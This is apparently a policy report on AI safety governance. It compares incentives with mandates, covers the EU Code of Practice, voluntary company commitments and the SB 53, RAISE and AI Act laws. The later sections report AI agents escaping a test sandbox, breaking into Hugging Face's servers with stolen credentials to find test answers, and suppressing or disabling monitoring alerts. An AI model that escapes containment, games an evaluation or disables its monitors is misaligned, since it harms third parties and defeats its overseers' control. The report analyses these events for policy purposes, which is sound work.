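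Meta declined to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice on 18 July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta complained that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, while the Commission says it adds no duties to those in the Act. If the Commission is right, Meta gave up a convenience without avoiding any duties. But if the Code does go beyond the Act, signing would have committed Meta to work that the law did not require, and refusing was a reasonable business decision.

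Two weeks later, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach (Shah, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). A company that skips a chapter loses only that chapter's benefits, so xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

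Letting companies sign one chapter at a time brought in xAI, which might have rejected the whole package. This option could equally have let developers sign the easy chapters and skip safety, but xAI signed the safety chapter and skipped the others. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also follows that chapter in naming four main areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But a written framework is weak evidence of what a company does when a launch date is approaching.

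By September 2026, 21 organizations had signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. Meta still had not signed, nor had the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. In July 2026, Meta did sign a different EU code on labeling AI-generated content, five days before the related legal duties took effect. That did not reverse its earlier refusal, because the two codes support different parts of the Act (PPC Land, 2026).

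This is a better turnout than we would expect from the first table in this section. Several of the companies with the most capable models signed, perhaps because they already did much of what the safety chapter describes. Signing the Code also commits them to managing risks, not to giving up their competitive position, so it is little evidence of who would accept a reward for holding back.

Refusing to sign also does not show that a company is more dangerous. Meta objected to legal uncertainty, and xAI objected to copyright rules while accepting the safety chapter. A refusal shows only that the company expects the drawbacks of signing to outweigh the benefits. Still, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have all published prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If one of these companies released a model with dangerous capabilities, the good behavior of the 21 signatories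 would not make up for it.

Under an incentives-only policy, a developer that declined to sign would have no further obligations. In Europe, the AI Act bound Meta and xAI regardless of what they signed. Models put on the market from 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start, and older models have until August 2027. The AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, gain access to models for evaluation, require changes and impose fines, whether or not a provider signed the Code.

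The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security and safety, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether those that refused the Code got more questions, as the Commission had warned they might.

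In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to have complied with the substance of all three chapters in another way. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Companies can still decline the Code, but they now risk a fine if they refuse to explain themselves.

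### Would a buyers' credit move foreign sellers?

Arbel expects the proposed credit for buyers of certified AI services to influence foreign developers too, just as American energy-efficiency policy led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products. But Arbel attributes that worldwide change partly to tax advantages and partly to "US energy-efficiency standards". Some of those standards were compulsory. Federal law has long set minimum efficiency levels for refrigerators and fuel-economy requirements for cars, which foreign manufacturers could not avoid by forgoing a credit. The redesigns are good evidence that access to a large market can change foreign products, but they don't show that a credit alone would have done so.

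Suppose a foreign developer sells $200 million of AI services a year to American businesses and keeps $60 million after expenses. Certification would cost it $40 million a year. If it were certified, a 10 percent credit would give its customers back $20 million. Even if the developer raised its prices enough to capture all of that, it would not recover the cost of certification. If the law instead allowed only certified services to be sold, the developer would get certified, because paying $40 million would be better than losing $60 million.

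The credit could be stronger than this suggests. If customers saw little difference between the foreign service and a certified American one, a 10 percent price gap might drive most of them away, and the developer would lose nearly as much as under a ban. Arbel's proposal is therefore most likely to work in a crowded market for similar products. It would have the least effect on a developer whose model was much better than the alternatives, and that model may also have the most dangerous capabilities.

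Under a market-access rule, the developer would stop selling in the United States if certification cost $80 million. American customers would lose a service they valued, and people elsewhere would go on using an uncertified model. With a credit instead, Americans could keep buying the service. Neither the rule nor the credit affects a developer with no American customers.

The European experience favors rules on market access, at least as a way to draw companies into a process. Most of the prominent frontier developers that signed the Code are American, and they signed to make it easier to comply with a foreign law. No country has tried a buyers' credit for certified AI on a large enough scale to compare the two. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu have not signed, which is a reason not to expect too much from market access either. They may be complying by another route, as the law allows, or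 they may have decided that European customers are not worth the effort.

### Why states hold out

Governments face a version of the developers' dilemma, but no higher authority can tax them all and pay out rewards. Suppose ten countries could each adopt safety rules at a cost of 3, and each country's rules would give all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. If all ten adopt the rules, each gets 10 in benefits at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 7. But a country that stays out while the other nine take part gets 9 at no cost. Whatever the others do, each country is better off by 2 if it stays out.

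A payment of slightly more than 2 would persuade a country to join, but someone has to provide the money. Each country would prefer that others did, and one that might have joined for free has a reason to hold out for payment. When states reward each other for joining, they can therefore free ride on both the safety rules and the fund that pays for the rewards.

Trade restrictions work differently because each new member increases the loss from staying out. Suppose an outsider loses 0.6 for each member that restricts trade with it, and the members lose nothing. With three members, an outsider loses 1.8, which is less than the 2 it saves by staying out. With four, it loses 2.4, so it joins. The rest then join until all ten are in, so the difficulty is getting the first four.

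The economist William Nordhaus studied this problem for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015), using a model of the world economy. In the model, coalitions that didn't penalize outsiders were stable only if they cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties on countries that stayed out could hold together a large coalition that made deep cuts. The model assumes that governments weigh costs and benefits sensibly, and no climate club on that scale has tested the result.

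The lesson applies only partly to AI. A climate club that covers most of the world's emissions achieves most of the benefit, but nine careful countries may not prevent an AI catastrophe if a tenth hosts a reckless developer. Penalties are also hard to use against the countries that matter most. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to figures from a United Nations scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. An agreement between the two would cover about 90 percent of that computing power, but either could retaliate against a club that tried to force it to join.

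The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that payments and trade restrictions together can help persuade countries to join a treaty. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In 1990 they also agreed to create a fund, financed by richer members, to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

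The order of events suggests that both the trade threat and the money mattered. The trade threat had not been enough to bring in China and India, which had good reason to resent paying for a problem that richer countries had largely caused. Money alone would have left any country free to refuse it and sell CFCs to the rest of the world. Because the two operated together for most of the treaty's life, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The treaty also had advantages that may not exist for AI. Only a few companies made CFCs, substitutes were on the way, and customs officers could inspect shipments, whereas an AI model can cross a border as a file.

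### Trading chips and benefits for safety

Chips are easier to track than models, and several proposals for international agreements rely on controlling them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would give countries access to the most advanced AI chips if they regulated frontier AI. Because these chips are rare and expensive, and companies need each new generation to stay competitive, suppliers could withhold the next shipment from a country that broke its promises. Cash is hard for a government to recover once it has been paid. Only a small group of countries would need to participate actively.

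Whether the agreement counts as a reward or a penalty depends on a country's current access to chips. A country that already buys them freely could lose that access. According to the proposal, large importers with no effective frontier regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might object, and some people would probably see the plan as hostile to China. The proposal's response to the second concern is that export controls at the time already cut China off from advanced chips, so an agreement would at least offer a way to regain access in return for verifiable assurances.

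That reply is partly fair, but the offer loses value as China gets better at making its own chips. Offering access to chips also gives no leverage over the countries that control the supply. The United States has most of the computing power and could use the agreement to discipline everyone else without accepting any limits itself. Countries that suspected this would have good reason to refuse.

Another approach is to share the benefits of AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes plans to give AI resources and technology to countries that sign. This would appeal mainly to countries that are not at the forefront of AI development, so adverse selection reappears between states, with the offer most attractive to those whose developers pose the least danger. Their participation could still be valuable, since it would leave fewer places for a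 reckless developer to move to. Leading countries might also gain, because sharing AI could win their companies a larger share of the world market. That gives them a reason to share the technology, but not much reason to slow down or submit to inspection.

The same review describes a plan by Trager and others that comes closer to a climate club. States would have their AI rules certified, and to stay certified they would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China took part, other countries would have a strong reason to follow. The plan leaves open what would make those two join, the same problem as finding the first four members in the ten-country example.

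Fear of being cheated is a large part of that difficulty. Each government may accept limits if it can be sure that the other is keeping to them, but neither wants inspectors in its most secret laboratories. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a device to AI chips that would confirm how their owners use them without revealing anything else. Governments could also set the device to enforce rules automatically. Automatic enforcement is meant for actors that deterrence fails to stop, such as terrorist groups that do not care about punishment and powerful states that can resist it.

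Such a device would be the purest form of mandate, because the chip's user could not choose to break the rule and accept the penalty. But it would have to withstand tampering by a determined government, which would be hard to engineer. Chips already in use would not have it, and a country that made its own chips could leave it out. Someone would therefore still have to persuade the major chip-making countries to install it, and rewards such as compensation for manufacturers or access to foreign markets might help.

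Meanwhile, the two leading powers are courting partners for other purposes. Tanner and colleagues report that by the summer of 2026, 24 parties had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries issued a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A country that can get chips, models and technical help from one of these groups without accepting safety rules has little reason to accept such rules from the other.

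## Have AI companies kept safety promises that no law enforces?

Unlike Europe's Code of Practice, which is backed by a law, most of the safety promises that AI companies have made since 2023 were backed by neither a law nor a material reward. Whether companies kept them is therefore evidence of what companies will do out of goodwill and concern for reputation, but only weak evidence of what they would do for money. A company that broke its promises might have kept them if offered a large enough tax credit.

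Companies' record of keeping voluntary promises still matters for an incentives-only policy, because under such a policy every safety measure the government doesn't pay for depends on a company's promises. The record also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check what a company has done.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognize AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

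The promises were narrower than they sounded. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), those about particular models covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then available. A company could have released a model as capable as GPT-4 without being committed to test it. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Claims Journal (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

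*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) later assessed whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. It used the commitments' own wording to turn them into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise about risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point for each yes that was supported by enough evidence in its own documents published by the end of 2024.

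The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that promotes safety practices for advanced models. Each scored at least 60 percent, so the other ten companies averaged no more than about 45 percent.

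Joining the forum may not be why its members did better. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign, and all six train large models of their own, so the commitments suited them better than they suited a company like Salesforce, which mainly sells business software. The pattern is still mildly encouraging for voluntary policy, because the companies with the most capable models showed the most evidence of keeping their commitments.

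The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have averaged only a little over 50 percent.

Some of those zeros are weaker evidence of broken promises than they appear. Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories largely do not develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. A careful company also has more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other subject. But a company can confirm that it restricts access to its weights without helping anyone steal them, and five companies did publish something about their security.

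### What a disclosure score leaves out

A score of 52 percent reflects only what companies disclosed, so they may have kept more of their promises than that. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company that kept the other seven without disclosing it would have scored nothing for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend their method by arguing that the promises were public and that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

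The scores can also be too high, because they rely only on what the companies said about themselves, and an exaggerated claim could earn the same point as an accurate one. OpenAI had the best score, yet according to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. One episode almost two years after the study's cutoff does not discredit the scores, but a study of published documents would miss this kind of conduct.

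The scores also don't measure whether a promise changed what a company did, since a company can keep a promise by continuing what it was already doing. In March 2023, OpenAI described how outside experts had red-teamed GPT-4. Four months later, it promised the White House that it would do such testing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything because of it.

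The researchers' firmest finding is that the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public. As a result, more than a year later, after reading hundreds of documents, the researchers were still highly uncertain about what had happened. That evidence would not be enough for a tax office to pay out a credit. A reward scheme would at least give companies a reason to produce better records, since they would have to prove their work to get the money.

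### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The central promise was more specific than those of 2023. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company would publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It would not develop or release a model that it could not keep below that level.

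Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with one, all of them Seoul signatories. Several were late, including xAI, which had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and took another six months to finish it. The 12 included most of the leading American developers but not Mistral AI of France or Zhipu of China.

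The quality of the frameworks was a bigger problem than their number. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company could have reached 52 percent by adopting all the best practices already found in the 12 frameworks.

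These criteria are stricter than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke its promise. But one of the most common gaps is harder to excuse. Most companies did not specify which capabilities would lead them to pause development, and a promise to stop at an intolerable level of risk has little force if the company never decides what that level is.

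Vague wording also makes it hard to establish that a company has broken its commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published the safety documentation only weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the initial release experimental, said it was honoring its commitments. Because the commitments were voluntary, no regulator or court had the authority to decide whether an experimental release to the public counts as a release, and the dispute faded.

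Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic said it made little sense to bind itself alone while its competitors pressed ahead. That may well be true, and the same reasoning led both developers in the opening example to skip their tests.

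### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In 2023, OpenAI promised to give a safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was a better test of goodwill than most promises because it set a specific amount, and keeping it would have meant giving up chips that could have trained or run commercial products.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not keep its promise. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Arbel's figure of 1 to 2 percent is consistent with these accounts. But the accounts come from departing staff and anonymous sources, and outsiders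 cannot check them because OpenAI did not publish the figures.

Even this promise was ambiguous. OpenAI said it would dedicate the computing power "over the next four years", which could mean that the team would have its full share throughout or that its share would grow gradually. If the share was meant to grow gradually, 5 percent of OpenAI's 2023 capacity would have been on schedule after a year. If total capacity had tripled by then, that would have been only 1.7 percent of the new total. So a team with 1 to 2 percent might have had far less than it expected without OpenAI clearly breaking its promise.

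OpenAI disbanded the team before the first year was up, so this defense matters little. But the ambiguity would be a serious problem for any policy that tried to reward such a pledge. A government paying OpenAI to keep the pledge would have had to specify how to count the chips, when the team should get them, and what would happen if the company reorganized.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

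The latest large promise goes by two names. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the signed document was titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The same day, President Trump published it on social media under the name "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also use in *AISN #83*. Both names refer to one agreement, since accounts under each describe the same six companies and the same four points.

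Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The December announcements list Musk's company as SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments and scored fairly well on them, are not among the six.

The text starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out what it calls "four layers of controls and audits":

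1. Each company should have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
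3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent board committee should oversee all this work. The control teams and the auditors, both internal and external, report to it, and it should make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless.

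The September document had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some:

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
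| External audit | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The promise about the board committee is the weakest, because each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table before any outside auditor had completed an assessment.

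None of these dates has passed yet, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will keep their word. Drawing on the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify the results. Those recommendations are a useful standard for judging the design now.

The Joint Commitment does better than its predecessor on the second count because it has fewer signatories and concentrates on companies that train and deploy frontier models. It also has officials assigned to follow up on it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. Another official will build a system for labs to warn the government early about hacks and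 other problems. The Biden White House set up nothing similar to monitor the 2023 promises.

The agreement is less impressive on precision. Nobody has defined "robust" controls, and the auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, not whether they are strong enough. For example, if a company decides to check its models for dangerous biological knowledge once a year and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even if the company releases a new model every month. The minimum standards due in January could close this gap, but the companies themselves will have to write them, since the agreement refers to internal standards.

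The public would learn little either way, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings. Wang and colleagues could at least look for evidence that companies had done the public reporting they promised in 2023. A future study of the Joint Commitment might be able to confirm that six companies hired auditors, but not what any of the auditors concluded.

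### "Morally binding"

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and notes that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that frontier models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into". Developers do know their models best, but this is at least as much a reason to give outsiders access and expertise as to leave companies alone. The agreement itself requires external auditors, which assumes that outsiders can do useful work.

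A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which can include making untrue public claims about their practices. But Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission. It would also be hard to prove that a company had deceived anyone by calling its controls "robust".

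Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the agreement as a start. David Sacks treated it as closer to complete, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, as Basu reports.

Londono of the Cato Institute considers the agreement "in many ways a positive step" but cautions that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. That view is reasonable, because the agreement creates a structure for oversight but lets the companies decide what that oversight involves.

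Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, rejected the general approach before the signing. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a Brookings Institution article, he stresses the need to ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest. This objection would apply even if all six companies kept every promise they made in September. Their boards owe duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, so a committee might find a risk acceptable to them without asking whether it was acceptable to everyone else. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further after the signing, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race could reduce the risks.

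The agreement could do some good while Congress debates. A company with no internal team checking its safety controls will be better off with one, and an external auditor might find faults that staff have missed or been afraid to report. But five of the six signatories had already promised external red-teaming in 2023, so the agreement is partly a second attempt to get the same companies to accept outside scrutiny.

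### When companies have held back

The strongest evidence for voluntary restraint is two pauses at OpenAI that no law required and no government paid for. In August 2026, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's own *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

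The pauses were a real sacrifice for OpenAI in a close race. They count against the bleakest view of voluntary action, that AI companies never sacrifice anything for safety unless someone compensates them. OpenAI also made lasting changes. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The pauses are less reassuring because OpenAI was reacting to failures that its safeguards had not predicted. The August announcement came a month after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the September pause followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. A company that waits for a failure before stopping is relying on the first failure being small.

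OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act on both failures. A model that escapes its test environment can damage the company's systems, frighten its customers and lead to lawsuits. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will hold back when a danger is visible and threatens the company itself, but weaker evidence that it will do so when the harm would fall mostly on outsiders.

OpenAI was also under political pressure. In September, senators were drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models, and the White House was preparing its agreement. OpenAI may have stopped because its engineers were alarmed, because its executives wanted to show Washington that they could be trusted, or both. Nobody outside the company can say how long the pauses would have lasted without that pressure.

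OpenAI also kept selling its products during the pause in training. On 29 September, it held its annual developer event and presented new products, including a personal assistant designed to work more independently. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime. OpenAI had interrupted its research for eleven days, but keeping a promise to withhold a finished model that customers were waiting to buy would cost it much more.

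## What have binding AI safety laws achieved?

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two binding laws covered the company: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act. New York had passed a third, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but it had not taken effect. These laws have turned some of the industry's voluntary promises into legal duties. There is much less evidence that they have changed how developers build and test models. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of them.

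### What the three laws require

The three laws mostly require companies to assess their own risks, write down how they will manage them, and disclose some of the results. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, and how it protects its model weights. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's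 Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

A large developer is then legally required to follow its own framework, which is the main difference from the Seoul commitments. It also may not make materially false statements about its compliance. But the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore does not prevent the kind of retreat Anthropic made in February 2026, when it dropped a promise about training more capable models.

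The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report incidents but does not face these fines. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

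New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, notes that the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but does not protect whistleblowers. An early version also required outside evaluations, but after fierce opposition, lawmakers required developers only to disclose whether they had used any. Hochul's office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

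The EU's AI Act places duties on more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but not those for general-purpose models.

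| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
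| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (City & State PA, 2026). It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but the models got out. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers.

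About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on other customer-facing models or applications.

OpenAI says it learned of the incident only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Slow detection is a problem for any reporting law. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company with poor monitoring can repeatedly fail to notice incidents and still meet every deadline.

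Even after the discovery, California's position was that the break-in fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
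2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

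The attack was the type of event covered by the second category, which includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but the known damage was far too small to qualify. The attack did not fit the first or third category either, because no deaths or injuries were reported.

The fourth category is harder to dismiss. Its exception for tests does not obviously apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just escaping a weak sandbox, and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

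Lawmakers chose this narrow scope. Late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The limit spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also excludes near misses, which could warn regulators before anybody gets hurt. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report a model's unrequested autonomous behavior if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

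New York's law required nothing because it was not yet in effect. It is less clear what EU rules required. The AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice that OpenAI signed is broader and calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a signatory's model. OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover research on unreleased models, though that argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on sale in Europe. The AI Office could not enforce any of these rules until 2 August. The Act does not require it to publish incident reports, so outsiders have no routine way to learn whether OpenAI filed one.

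OpenAI publicly announced the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. On the state's reading, this was more than SB 53 required. But according to the state, OpenAI later told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the others may have been minor, but outsiders cannot judge that without the details.

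Another disclosure came closer to SB 53's fourth category. According to Boone's account of the state's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving the company and the danger was great enough, OpenAI had to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Such reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office will publish annual summaries starting in 2027, but without naming companies.

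In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request could be sincere and still serve the company's interests, since OpenAI was under pressure to make changes anyway and a stronger law would bind its competitors too.

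### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states had also jointly demanded an explanation of the breach. California opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

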